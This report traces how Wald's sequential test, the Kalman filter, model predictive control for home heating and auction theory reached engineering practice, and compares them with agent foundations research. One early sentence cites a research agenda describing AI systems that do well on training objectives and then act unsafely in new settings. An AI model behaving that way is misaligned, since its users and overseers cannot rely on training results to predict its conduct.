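# Formal Decision and Control Theories That Reached Engineering, Compared with Agent Foundations

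## What it means for a theory to reach engineering

Some of the mathematics used in working technology began as theory. The Kalman filter, a rule for estimating quantities such as position and velocity from noisy measurements, appeared in an engineering journal in 1960 and helped guide the Apollo 11 lander in 1969. Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 set the target for the error-correcting codes in mobile phones. The economic theory of auctions dates from the 1960s, and governments have used designs drawn from it to sell radio spectrum since 1994. Researchers in agent foundations, a younger field, hope their own theory will also end up in working systems, so it matters to them how these earlier theories came into use and how much of the finished technology they supplied.

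Agent foundations is mathematical research on what agents are and how they reason, decide and hold goals, pursued to help make advanced AI safe. It is part of alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Good results in training do not guarantee this. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, describes systems that do well on their training objective and then act unsafely in a different setting. *Our research agenda*, from the agent foundations group Dovetail, includes an explicit bet that mathematical conclusions about agents will apply in practice to the AI systems that society builds.

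### A thermostat as a worked example

An ordinary thermostat turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Nobody needs a theory for that. But suppose the owner wants the cheapest heating over the next day that still keeps the house comfortable. The best setting now depends on how fast the house will cool tonight, so someone has to write down how the house behaves. The simplest description treats the whole building as one lump of material:

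$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R} + Q$$

Here *T* is the indoor temperature, *T*<sub>out</sub> the outdoor temperature and *Q* the heat from the heater. *R* measures how well the walls insulate, and *C* is the energy needed to warm the house by one degree. The first term on the right is the heat leaking through the walls.

This equation is a model, a mathematical description of a system, and the theory's results depend on it. The indoor temperature is the model's state, the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will behave. Caltech's *System Modeling*, a chapter from a course on feedback control, explains that the choice of model depends on the question, so one physical system may have several models at different levels of detail. For example, an architect worried about damp in the same house would use a different equation.

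The owner's wish also has to become a number. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, report an experiment that did this in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana with an electric heat pump. Their cost for a day, in dollars, was

$$J = 0.80\,\max_t u_t + \sum_{t=1}^{24}\left(0.15\,u_t + w\,|T_t - T^{*}_t|\right)$$

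where *u*<sub>t</sub> is the electrical power used in hour *t*, in kilowatts, and *T*\*<sub>t</sub> is the temperature the occupants asked for. The first term charges for the highest power draw of the day, the second for energy, and the third puts a price *w* on each degree of discomfort. *J* is a performance measure, the quantity by which the designers judge a design. In other fields it might be estimation error, fuel used or bits per second.

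Given a model and a performance measure, an optimal rule for choosing inputs scores at least as well as any other rule. In the Indiana house, a computer used the weather forecast every hour to calculate the 24 hourly power levels with the lowest total cost. It applied only the first, took a new temperature reading an hour later and solved the problem again. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

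A theorem about such a rule always depends on assumptions. The plan is the cheapest one if the house obeys the equation, the forecast is right, the equipment delivers the power requested, and the prices reflect what the occupants want. If someone props the back door open, the equation no longer describes the house, and the proof gives no guarantee.

Model error is the difference between the mathematical description and the real system. Mulayim and colleagues encountered several kinds. Their fitted model's predictions differed from the measured temperature by about 0.4 °C on average. The computer could not set the heat pump's power directly because it had no access to the manufacturer's control logic. Instead, it set the thermostat to the temperature it predicted for the next hour, rounded to half a degree, on the assumption that the thermostat would then use roughly the right amount of power.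 The thermostat also read its own sensor, while the model used a different one in the return air duct.

The house still used about 20 percent less heating energy than under its existing controls, at comparable outdoor temperatures. Some of that saving must have come from cooler rooms, since the old controls held a constant 21 °C and the new schedule's targets were 20 °C by day and 18 °C at night. The team also tried a second controller, which learned its settings from the house's records and kept adjusting them in use. It saved about 22 percent, with an uncertainty range of 14 to 30 percent, so the two were nearly equal on energy. But on a cold day the second controller kept the house a degree below what the occupants had asked for, and the first performed better once the team accounted for comfort.

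The learning controller also saved energy even though its model was plainly wrong in places. At one point its fitted numbers implied that sunshine cooled the house. *Dynamics and State-Space Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a clearer example. Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory wanted to cut the cost of cooling a house in Austin, Texas. Their detailed simulator had thousands of variables and was too slow to plan with, so they planned with a one-lump equation like the one above, which could be two degrees off on a hot afternoon. The schedule they found cools the house early in the morning, when power is cheap, and lets it warm up through the expensive hours. In the detailed simulator (not in a real house), this schedule cut peak compressor power by about 70 percent and cooling cost by about 60 percent. The simple equation included the one feature the decision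 depended on, which is that a building stores heat and cold. A model error matters if correcting it would change the decision. Even a small error of that kind can be ruinous, so the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does.

Turning an optimal rule into a working product usually takes a good deal that no theorem supplies. *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) illustrates this with suspension bridges. In the simple theoretical model, gravity is the only force and the beams are perfectly rigid. Bridge designers also have to deal with metals, soils, wind and moving water, and they settle many of those questions with physical or computer models because nobody can solve them on paper. The Indiana heating system also relied on two factors that the team found by experiment. Every 12 hours, the program searched for the lowest discomfort price *w* that would keep the predicted share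 of dissatisfied occupants under 10 percent. It then multiplied that price by 1.1 for the day and by 0.2 for the night.

### Four things a theory can give

A theory contributes to engineering most directly by supplying a procedure to run. A programmer can code the hourly heating calculation without following the proof behind it. The same is true of the Kalman filter, a short series of matrix operations repeated for each new measurement. Procedures are also the easiest contribution to trace, because the equipment either runs the calculation or doesn't.

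A theory can instead supply a limit. Setting the left side of the house equation to zero shows that a heater giving *Q* kilowatts can hold the house at most *R* × *Q* degrees above the outdoor temperature. At the Indiana team's value for the outer walls, about 2 degrees per kilowatt, 10 kilowatts of heat can keep the house 20 degrees warmer than the air outside. On a night of −10 °C, the house will settle at 10 °C, and making it warmer would take a bigger heater or better walls, not better software. Engineers can use a limit to judge how much improvement is still possible and when to stop searching, though it doesn't give them a design. A famous example is Shannon's channel capacity, the highest rate at which data can cross a noisy channel with as few errors as desired.

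A theory can also supply concepts that organize design. Anyone who understands that a building stores heat can think of cooling it before the hours when electricity is expensive, without solving an equation, and the product *R* × *C* gives a rough idea of how many hours the effect will last. Historians find this kind of influence harder to trace, because engineers absorb a vocabulary without citing its source.

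Finally, a theory helps engineers diagnose why designs fail. A room often keeps warming after the heater has switched off, which the one-lump model cannot explain. Adding the temperature of the walls as a second number in the state explains it, because the walls have absorbed heat and are still passing it to the air. An engineer who knows this will switch the heater off earlier instead of replacing the temperature sensor.

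Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety* divides the uses of theory into direct calculation, proofs of concept, disproofs of practicality and qualitative descriptions of behaviour. The group doubts that agent foundations will be useful for direct calculation and expects mostly qualitative results. Theories that succeeded by giving engineers a procedure are therefore weak evidence that agent foundations will succeed.

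### Regular use, and how to date it

In this report, a theory has reached engineering when people who did not create it use it regularly. A successful demonstration is not enough. In an Indiana trial of learning controllers for home heating, the designers ran their own controllers, and each controller produced 23 days of usable data. Before that trial, the published field experiments on learning controllers in homes that Mulayim and colleagues knew of totaled 43 days. On that evidence, learning controllers for home heating had not reached engineering in 2025, though they may well have a future. A limit, a concept or a diagnosis may not involve a device. In that case, regular use means that working engineers consult the result when they decide what to build.

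Lag is the time from a theory's first publication to its first regular use in practice. It is hard to measure, as studies of medicine show. People often repeat that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that quantified such delays and found few of them comparable. Three estimates came to 17 years but measured different parts of the process, and one of them was the sum of results from unrelated studies. Only one study measured the delay until actual use in practice. The review also notes that some delay is necessary to establish that a treatment is safe and works, so a long lag is not in itself a failure.

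The same problem arises in engineering. Two years after the Kalman filter's publication, Smith, Schmidt and McGee (1962), in *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation*, worked out how a spacecraft flying around the Moon could use filter theory to find its position and velocity. The Moon landing followed seven years later. The lag ends with the 1962 paper only if a design study counts as use, which it does not under the definition above.

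The choice of starting point can affect the measured lag even more. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, dates the beginnings of auction theory to the 1960s and its first serious influence on practice to 1993 and 1994, a lag of some three decades. By Roth's account, the American spectrum auction design took only about a year from commission to delivery. Both figures are right, but the second is for a particular design built on the theory, and the definition of lag used here starts from the theory itself.

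Occasionally the engineering comes before the theory. American hospitals began matching new doctors to jobs through a successful central clearinghouse in 1951, eleven years before David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published their theory of such matchings. Theorists became involved in the 1990s, when Roth led a redesign of the clearinghouse.

### The cases and the questions

The cases are formal theories of decision, estimation, communication, control and incentives whose use is well documented: Abraham Wald's sequential test, which determines when an inspector stops sampling; the Kalman filter; Shannon's information theory; optimal control, the theory of choosing inputs over time to minimize a stated cost; and auction theory. All of them succeeded, so a feature they share may be just as common among theories that never reached engineering. The same six questions apply to each case.

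1. Who posed the problem? A theorist may have picked it for its mathematical interest, or an agency may have needed an answer by a certain date.
2. What did the theory assume? The assumptions that matter most are the ones engineers could not make true, like the obedient heat pump in Indiana.
3. What did anyone compute from it? Some theories produced numbers that went straight into equipment, while others changed what engineers tried to build.
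4. What broke on first use? The fault need not lie in the mathematics. Economists designed only parts of California's electricity market, and regulators kept control of the rest. Wholesale prices then rose far above the regulated prices that consumers paid, which, as Roth recounts, brought the utility companies close to bankruptcy.
5. Who repaired it? If the theorists did, the repair may have become part of the theory. If engineers did it by trial and error, some of the credit for the success belongs outside the theory.
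6. How long did it take? Where the endpoints are open to argument, the answer is a range of years.

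## Wald's sequential test in wartime inspection

Abraham Wald's sequential test began with a naval officer's complaint. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared types of ammunition by firing a number of rounds that statisticians had fixed in advance. Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance objected that this could be wasteful. *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* (QuantEcon) quotes his remark that a seasoned officer might see after a few thousand or even a few hundred rounds that a new method was obviously worse than the old one, or better than anyone had hoped. Schuyler wanted a rule, written down beforehand, for when the firing could end early. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin et al., 2020), his immediate concern was the chance that anti-aircraft fire would hit a dive bomber flying straight at the gun.

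He took the complaint to W. Allen Wallis, who directed research at the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia University that advised the armed forces. Its members included Wald, the statistician Harold Hotelling and the economist Milton Friedman. About 30 young women, mostly mathematics graduates, did the computing. The group carried out hundreds of studies on subjects such as rocket fuel inspection and the mix of ammunition in aircraft guns.

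*The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a historian's account, describes the usual factory procedure. An inspector tested a sample of fixed size from each lot, a batch that the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole, and rejected the lot if too many items failed. Some inspectors stopped early, and felt justified in doing so, when the results looked very good or very bad. The Navy asked the group whether this was legitimate and what rule should govern it. Industry already had a partial answer from Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, who in 1929 had proposed taking a small sample first and a second one only in borderline cases.

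Wallis and Friedman saw in early 1943 that a test designed for early stopping might beat the standard tests, even if it would be worse at any fixed sample size. According to Wallis's 1980 memoir, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), Friedman said they might never hit on a bigger idea. But Wallis doubted that they had the mathematics to develop it, and they decided to give it away, knowing that they might get no credit. Wald was unenthusiastic at their first meeting. He phoned the next day to say that the idea made sense but that he expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that such tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to construct them. *Testing randomness* (2019) dates his design to April 1943.

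### How the test works

Suppose a lot with 10 percent defective items is good enough to accept and one with 30 percent is bad enough to reject. The buyer chooses the error rates α, the chance of rejecting a good lot, and β, the chance of accepting a bad one. Here both are 5 percent.

The inspector tests items one at a time and keeps a running number called the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the results so far fit a bad lot than a good one:

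$$R_n = \frac{f_1(x_1)}{f_0(x_1)} \times \frac{f_1(x_2)}{f_0(x_2)} \times \cdots \times \frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}$$

Here *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) is the probability of result *x* if the lot is bad, and *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is its probability if the lot is good. A defective item is three times as likely in the bad lot (0.30 against 0.10), so it multiplies the ratio by 3. A sound item multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or 0.778. The ratio starts at 1, and after each item the inspector does one of three things:

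- reject the lot if the ratio has reached the upper bound, (1 − β)/α = 0.95/0.05 = 19;
- accept the lot if the ratio has fallen to the lower bound, β/(1 − α) = 0.05/0.95 = 1/19;
- otherwise, test another item.

If the first three items are defective, the ratio rises to 27 and the inspector rejects the lot. If the first twelve are sound, the ratio falls to 0.049, just below 1/19, and the inspector accepts it. In a mixed run, one defective item offsets a little more than four sound ones.

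Nobody on the factory floor has to multiply anything, because a clerk can work out the limits in advance:

| Items tested so far | Accept if defectives are at most | Reject if defectives are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (too early) | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 6 |
| 30 | 3 | 8 |
| 40 | 5 | 10 |

A bad lot is at least *A* times as likely as a good one to produce any given sequence of results that ends in rejection at the upper bound *A*. Adding up these sequences shows that the chance of rejecting a bad lot (1 − β) must be at least *A* times the chance of rejecting a good one (α). So *A* can be no more than (1 − β)/α, and by the same reasoning the lower bound can be no less than β/(1 − α). Wald used these limits as the bounds.

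The bounds would give exactly the chosen error rates if the ratio always landed on one of them. In practice it jumps past, as when a third defective takes it from 9 to 27. Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, explains that Wald ignored this overshoot to get his approximation. Ignoring it can raise either error rate only slightly, in the example to at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 percent. The approximation makes the bounds depend only on α and β, so the same 19 and 1/19 can be used for shells, fuses or cloth.

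### How much inspection it saves

The smallest fixed sample that meets both error rates in the example is 41 items, with rejection at eight or more defectives. By Wald's formulas, the sequential test inspects an average of about 23 items from a lot with 10 percent defective and 17 from one with 30 percent. It needs fewer items from the worse lot because each defective moves the ratio so far. The true averages are a few items higher because the formulas also ignore overshoot.

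Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the average saving in observations for an idealized stream of continuous data, which approximates many tests on separate items. With equal error rates of 5 percent, the sequential test needs 51 percent fewer observations on average than the best fixed-size test. At 1 percent, it needs 58 percent fewer. When the error rates are equal, the saving is always between 36 and 75 percent, but even a 70 percent saving requires an error rate of about 2 in 10 million. With unequal error rates there is no guaranteed minimum, and in extreme cases the saving almost vanishes under the less favourable of the two hypotheses.

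Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz, one of the group's founding members, proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer items on average than Wald's, whether the lot is good or bad. Wald's earlier argument for this result ignored overshoot, so the full proof came five years after the test itself.

By then the method was in print and in use. An inspector who follows the table applies the optimal rule directly, so no engineer has to design equipment from the theorem first. The heating controller in the Indiana house, by contrast, needed multipliers that its designers found by experiment.

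### From secret report to standard practice

Wald set out the theory in a restricted report to the National Defense Research Committee in 1943. In a passage that Wojton and colleagues quote, he explained that the committee wanted to keep the results from the enemy because the savings were substantial and the test was simple to apply. He published an unrestricted mathematical identity behind the test in 1944, and the full theory in June 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

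The Statistical Research Group also produced *Sequential analysis of statistical data* (1945), a loose-leaf manual of applications with tables and diagrams, for people who would never read the proofs. Lai (2001), in *Sequential Analysis*, reports that governments and industries made wide use of the procedures that statisticians introduced in the decade after Wald's paper for acceptance sampling and life testing, which measures how long equipment runs before it fails. The lag between the theory and its regular use was therefore about two years if regular use began with the manual, and at most about twelve if it began with the later procedures. Either figure is short for a mathematical theory. It helped that the customer had asked for the answer and already employed inspectors who could use it.

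George Barnard, a British statistician, arrived at the same test independently, which suggests that the method would have reached factories soon even without Wald.

Users had to limit the length of the test. A run of mixed results can keep the ratio between its bounds for a long time, and a factory or proving ground has to book staff and equipment in advance. The US military handbook on reliability testing, MIL-HDBK-781A, includes test plans based on Wald's and tells planners to budget for the maximum permitted test time rather than the expected time. Stopping at a maximum changes the error rates somewhat, so the theorem does not exactly describe the test used in practice.

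### When the assumptions fail

The proof requires that items be independent, so that one result does not change the odds of the next. Suppose a faulty machine makes items in identical pairs, and the inspector tests them in the order they were made. The second item of each pair adds no information, but the inspector still counts it as new evidence. With the bounds at 19 and 1/19, the inspector will reject about 12 percent of good lots and accept about 19 percent of bad ones, when both figures should be near 5 percent.

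In a warehouse, an inspector can easily make the results very nearly independent by drawing items at random from the whole of a large lot, regardless of how the machine was behaving. Few assumptions behind engineering theories are so easy to satisfy. Independence is harder to achieve in gunnery trials, because successive rounds share the same barrel, crew and weather. Lai notes that the likelihood ratio can also handle dependent results, but this requires specifying their joint probabilities.

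The theorem also covers only the two defect rates that the buyer named. A real lot might have 19 percent defective, so that the effects of sound and defective items roughly cancel and the ratio has no consistent trend. In the example, the average then rises above 30 items but stays below 41. Lai shows that with much stricter error rates, the average for such intermediate lots can be considerably larger than the fixed sample. A buyer who sees many of these lots may therefore lose most of the saving in items inspected.

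Theorists corrected the test's weaknesses. In 1957 Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss posed the problem of keeping the average number of observations low when the true value lies between the two being tested, and in 1976 Gary Lorden found a nearly optimal solution that tracks two likelihood ratios at once. Tze Leung Lai later replaced the fixed alternatives with an estimate that the tester updates as results come in. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) review this work, which gives a general framework for testing hypotheses that cover a range of values.

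### Medicine, websites and military testing

Medical researchers took an interest in Wald's test within a few years, because stopping a trial early spares patients the worse treatment. But the test requires a look at the data after every result, which isn't feasible in a trial spread over many hospitals where neither doctors nor patients know who is receiving which drug. In 1977 Stuart Pocock introduced a design in which researchers examine the results in groups, at a few planned points. Its boundaries account for the greater chance of a false positive when researchers look at the data repeatedly. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance covers trials that change as data accumulate, and lists statistical efficiency and ethics among their advantages.

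Wald also developed a broader theory, statistical decision theory, in which a statistical method is a rule for turning data into actions. The user assigns a loss to each mistake and judges the rule by its average loss. In 1963 Francis Anscombe applied this approach to medicine. His model takes a fixed number of patients, tests two treatments on some of them in pairs, and gives the apparent winner to everyone else. Anscombe asked how long to keep testing, given that each extra pair puts another patient on the worse treatment. This question is arguably closer to a doctor's concerns than the error rates α and β, but group designs like Pocock's were still judged by those rates. One likely reason is that Anscombe's rule needs the total number of future patients, which nobody knows.

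The broad theory has therefore served more as a way to frame problems than as a procedure for solving them. In *Towards Machine Wald*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) use it to define an estimate's error as the average loss over the data that might have occurred. They also point out that there is no known way to reduce the design of a statistical model to a sequence of calculations, so people still do it by hand, and different teams reach different answers. Wald's sequential test avoids that difficulty because the model in a simple inspection is only a pair of defect rates.

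Companies that run online experiments, which show different versions of a web page to different visitors, use tests derived from the medical designs. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Sequential Testing" mean?*, a software vendor's glossary entry, describes one boundary for stopping because a change works and another for stopping because it is unlikely to. These boundaries serve the same purpose as Wald's 19 and 1/19, but they allow for a planned series of looks at the data.

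Wojton and colleagues found that the US Department of Defense, whose wartime predecessors commissioned the method, has underused sequential methods in recent testing, although armour tests still rely on them. Planners often fix the number of test runs early and write it into the programme's master plan. Scoring a run can take longer than the gap before the next one, and the parties may disagree about what a run showed.

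## The Kalman filter and lunar navigation

A shell takes several seconds to reach an aircraft, so anti-aircraft aiming equipment has to predict where the aircraft will be from readings that contain errors. In 1942, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found the best way to weight past readings to make this prediction.

A filter is a rule for extracting a signal from noisy readings. Wiener's filter multiplies each past reading by a weight that depends only on the reading's age, with the weights chosen to minimize the average squared error. Kailath (1974), in *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory*, explains that this solution assumed an endless record of past readings and a signal and noise whose statistics never changed. The hum of an engine at constant speed nearly meets these assumptions, but a spacecraft leaving Earth does not,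 because its speed and the pull of gravity keep changing and its record begins at launch.

Theorists spent the 1950s extending Wiener's method, and they wrote so many papers on minor variations that in 1958 the information theorist Peter Elias publicly asked his colleagues to stop. The results were complicated, awkward to update with each new reading, and hard to apply to several quantities at once. These difficulties became pressing with the first satellites, because every pass over a tracking station added readings of position and velocity.

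### Kalman's problem and his equations

Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born engineer and mathematician at the Research Institute for Advanced Studies in Baltimore, stated the problem differently. Wiener had started from the statistics of the signal. In *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960), Kalman started from a model of the system that produces it:

$$x_k = \Phi x_{k-1} + w_{k-1}, \qquad z_k = Hx_k + v_k$$

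The first equation describes how the state changes from one reading to the next, and the second how a reading depends on the state. The symbols are:

- *x*<sub>k</sub>, the state at reading number *k*, a column of numbers such as position and velocity;
- Φ, the transition matrix, which turns the last state into the present one;
- *w*, the process noise, meaning random disturbances to the system itself, such as gusts of wind;
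- *z*<sub>k</sub>, the reading;
- *H*, the matrix that converts a state into the reading that perfect instruments would give;
- *v*, the measurement noise.

Both kinds of noise average zero and are independent from one moment to the next. Two covariance matrices give their sizes, *Q* for the process noise and *R* for the measurement noise. The diagonal entries of a covariance matrix are the variances (average squared errors) of the individual quantities, and the other entries show how the errors in different quantities vary together.

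The filter stores only its latest estimate of the state, *x̂*, and the covariance matrix *P* of that estimate's errors. It first predicts both of them at the time of the next reading:

$$\hat{x}_k^- = \Phi\hat{x}_{k-1}, \qquad P_k^- = \Phi P_{k-1}\Phi^T + Q$$

The minus sign marks a value from before the reading, and *T* means that the matrix has its rows and columns swapped. When the reading arrives, the filter calculates a gain *K* and corrects the prediction:

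$$K_k = P_k^-H^T\left(HP_k^-H^T + R\right)^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^- + K_k\left(z_k - H\hat{x}_k^-\right), \qquad P_k = (I - K_kH)P_k^-$$

*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The bracket in the second line is the residual, the difference between the actual reading and the expected one. The gain determines how far the filter moves its estimate in response to the residual.

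Suppose a surveyor is tracking the distance to a buoy. The prior estimate is 100 metres with a variance of 4, and a rangefinder with noise variance 1 reads 103. The state is a single number, Φ and *H* are both 1, and the gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The estimate moves 0.8 of the way to the reading, to 102.4 metres, and its variance falls to (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

The buoy drifts before the second reading, which adds a process variance of 0.2. The estimate's variance is then 1.0, the same as the rangefinder's, so the gain is 0.5.

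| Reading | Estimate before | Variance before | Rangefinder | Gain | Estimate after | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100.0 | 4.0 | 103 | 0.8 | 102.4 | 0.8 |
| Second | 102.4 | 1.0 | 102 | 0.5 | 102.2 | 0.5 |

If the readings continue, the gain settles at about 0.36. Without the process variance, the gain would keep falling, to about 0.01 after a hundred readings, so the filter would hardly respond if the buoy then broke loose. The variances don't depend on the measured distances. If the first reading had mistakenly been 203 metres, the estimate would have jumped to 182.4 metres, and the filter would still have reported a variance of 0.8.

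The filter can also estimate a quantity that no instrument measures. *A Guided Tour of Kalman Filtering* (Hampton, 1975) uses the example of a radar that measures only an aircraft's position. Suppose the position variance is 1 m², the velocity variance is 4 m²/s², and the two errors are independent. After one second, the velocity error will have contributed to the position error. If the radar's noise variance is 5 m² and it places the aircraft 10 metres farther on than predicted, the filter raises the position estimate by 5 metres and the velocity estimate by 4 metres per second.

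When the model is right, no linear combination of the readings has a smaller average squared error than the filter's estimate. If the noise is also Gaussian (bell-shaped), no rule of any kind does better. Kailath reports that Kalman himself often stressed a different result, that the effects of a bad starting estimate and of rounding errors die out under certain technical conditions. In the buoy example, each reading eventually removes 36 percent of what remains of the initial error, so about 1 percent is left after ten readings.

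Others were close to the same equations. When Carl Friedrich Gauss helped astronomers find the asteroid Ceres, he updated his estimates one observation at a time, although the quantities he was estimating were fixed. Peter Swerling published step-by-step formulas for satellite orbits in 1958, and Ruslan Stratonovich independently derived Kalman's equations in the Soviet Union in 1960. Kailath attributes much of the advantage of Kalman's form to the digital computer, which easily repeats simple updating steps. Each new reading takes no longer to process than the first.

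### A flight around the Moon

Few people were interested in the theory at first, according to Richard Bucy, Kalman's co-author on a 1961 follow-up paper. The demand came from NASA, where Stanley Schmidt, head of the dynamics analysis branch at Ames Research Center in California, began work in 1959 on navigation for a flight around the Moon. According to SpaceRef's *Stanley Schmidt Former NASA Ames Aerospace Engineer Dies* (2015), his former boss, Harry Goett, gave him the assignment before President Kennedy announced the Moon programme.

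According to Aerospace America's *Rudolf Kalman's work became a mainstay in flight-control software*, Schmidt found Kalman's paper hard to understand but believed it held the answer. He invited Kalman to lecture at Ames. In I-Connect007's *Math Invented for Moon Landing Helps Your Flight Arrive on Time*, Schmidt's son recalls his father saying that the lecture showed him how to use Kalman's work. McGee and Schmidt (1985), in *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool*, describe the result as the filter's first publicly known application and say that it required reformulating Kalman's work.

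The main obstacle was that Kalman's theorem covers linear systems, and a flight to the Moon is not one. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so doubling an error in position does not simply double its later effects. The readings were nonlinear too. One of them was half the angle that Earth's disc fills in the sky, which for a spacecraft at distance *r* from the centre of an Earth of radius *R*<sub>0</sub> is

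$$\gamma = \arcsin\frac{R_0}{r}$$

The Ames group replaced such curves with straight lines. At a distance of 50,000 km, for example, each extra kilometre reduces γ by about 0.53 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). Slopes of this kind are the entries of the matrix *H*, and similar slopes for the equations of motion give Φ.

In the 1962 design study, Smith and colleagues first calculated the slopes along the planned trajectory, then made two improvements. The onboard computer would carry the estimate forward with the full equations of motion and use the straight-line approximation only for the covariance and gain. It would also recalculate the slopes around its current estimate, which on average lies closer to the true path than the plan does. The method would still work if the crew abandoned the mission and flew far from the planned route, as long as the estimate stayed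 reasonably good. Engineers now call this method the extended Kalman filter.

The Ames group also split Kalman's original recursion, which went straight from one prediction to the next, into one step for the passage of time and another for a reading, as in the equations above. This let the crew take sightings whenever it suited them. After each sighting, the computer stored the covariance and could switch off until the next.

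The extended Kalman filter came without a proof that it would work. In a linear problem, the gains do not depend on the readings, so engineers can calculate them before the flight. In the extended filter, the gains depend on slopes calculated at the current estimate, so a bad estimate produces a bad gain, which can make the next estimate worse.

### The 1962 simulation

Smith and colleagues tested the method on a digital computer. The simulated spacecraft was meant to pass 4,766 km above the Moon after 3.28 days and return to Earth. It started about 1.4 km off course, with a velocity error of about 2 metres per second. Without correction, these errors would have grown to a miss of 4,528 km near the Moon.

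The simulated crew made 20 sightings, six minutes apart, starting half an hour after the engines had put the craft on its way. Each sighting measured three angles, which together gave Earth's apparent size and direction. The team ran the same flight with four levels of instrument error: 5, 20, 50 and 200 seconds of arc. For scale, a one-centimetre coin 100 metres away appears about 20 seconds of arc wide.

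In every run, the filter's estimate of the coming miss rose towards the true 4,528 km, more slowly when the instruments were less accurate. With reading errors of 20 seconds of arc, the typical position error at the end of the sightings was about 4.8 km. The errors were largest along the line to Earth, because at 50,000 km a reading error of 20 seconds of arc shifts the calculated position by only 5 km sideways but changes the calculated distance by 38 km.

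Nearly doubling the sightings, to 39 in the same two hours, cut the typical position error by about 20 percent and the velocity error by 17 percent. If the estimates had come only from averaging the sightings, both errors would have fallen by about 28 percent. The gain was probably smaller because the filter also used prior information about the launch, which extra sightings do not improve.

The team compared the filter with simpler methods. A calculation from two sightings had errors about five times as large as the filter's. Another method smoothed the measured angles by least squares, which fits the curve with the smallest total squared error. It needed 156 sightings to match the filter's accuracy with 20. With the poorest instruments, it needed about 1,300.

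The Jet Propulsion Laboratory already had an optimal method, which processed all the observations together. Smith and colleagues showed that the two methods were mathematically equivalent when the reading errors were independent. But the laboratory's method required inverting a six-by-six matrix, while the filter required inverting at most a three-by-three matrix, or only a division if it processed the angles one at a time. Kalman's theory therefore gave NASA a calculation small enough for a spacecraft, though its estimates were no more accurate than those of the best existing method.

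The calculation was still demanding. The simulation program occupied about 13,000 words of memory on an IBM 704, a room-sized computer, and took about 15 minutes to run a two-and-a-half-hour flight. Memory was a bigger concern than speed because the filter had minutes to compute between sightings.

These results came from a simulated flight that satisfied nearly all of the filter's assumptions, so they show little about how it handles model error. The team did test one departure from those assumptions by adding a constant bias of 5 seconds of arc, as a misaligned telescope might, to one angle at a time. The bias raised the position and velocity errors by about a third when added to Earth's apparent size, but made almost no difference when added to either of the two angles that give Earth's direction. The team suggested adding the unknown bias to the state and letting the filter estimate it.

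### From MIT to Apollo

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed the Apollo guidance system, was working on the same problem. In *A Statistical Optimizing Navigation Procedure for Space Flight*, Battin (1961) derived the update from ordinary least squares, without detailed knowledge of the work at Ames. He credited Kalman with the step-by-step form of the estimator and Schmidt with pointing him to Kalman's paper. Battin's method processed one angle at a time, so the matrix inverse in the gain formula reduced to a division, which suited a small computer.

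Battin also used the covariance to plan the flight. At each decision point the program could take a sighting, fire the engine or do nothing. It could compare pairs of stars and planets to find the sighting that would reduce the predicted error most, and check whether that reduction was worth the effort. It could also advise against an engine firing when the uncertainty in the proposed correction was large compared with the correction.

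Rounding in computers with short word lengths caused a different problem. Suppose the estimate has a variance of 10,000 before a reading with noise variance 1. The gain should be about 0.9999, and the new variance just under 1. A computer that keeps three digits rounds the gain to 1.00 and gets a new variance of zero. Zero variance means the estimate is treated as perfect, so no later reading changes it. When the state has several quantities, rounding can even produce negative variances, which are meaningless.

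James Potter, also at the Instrumentation Laboratory, solved this by storing a square root of the covariance, a matrix *W* such that *P* = *WW*<sup>T</sup>. Any *W* gives variances of zero or more. For a single quantity his update is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W\sqrt{\frac{R}{W^2 + R}}$$

In the example *W* starts at 100, and the same three-digit computer gets 1.00, which is correct to three digits.

The Apollo flight programs used this form and processed one measurement at a time. They left out process noise, so the gain could fall towards zero, as in the buoy example. Each navigation phase therefore began from preset uncertainties in position and velocity, such as 10,000 feet and 10 feet per second for a rendezvous. When the lunar module navigated with its rendezvous radar, the state included position, velocity and the errors in the radar's angles. Before the computer accepted a correction, it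 displayed its size for an astronaut to approve, in case someone had sighted the wrong star.

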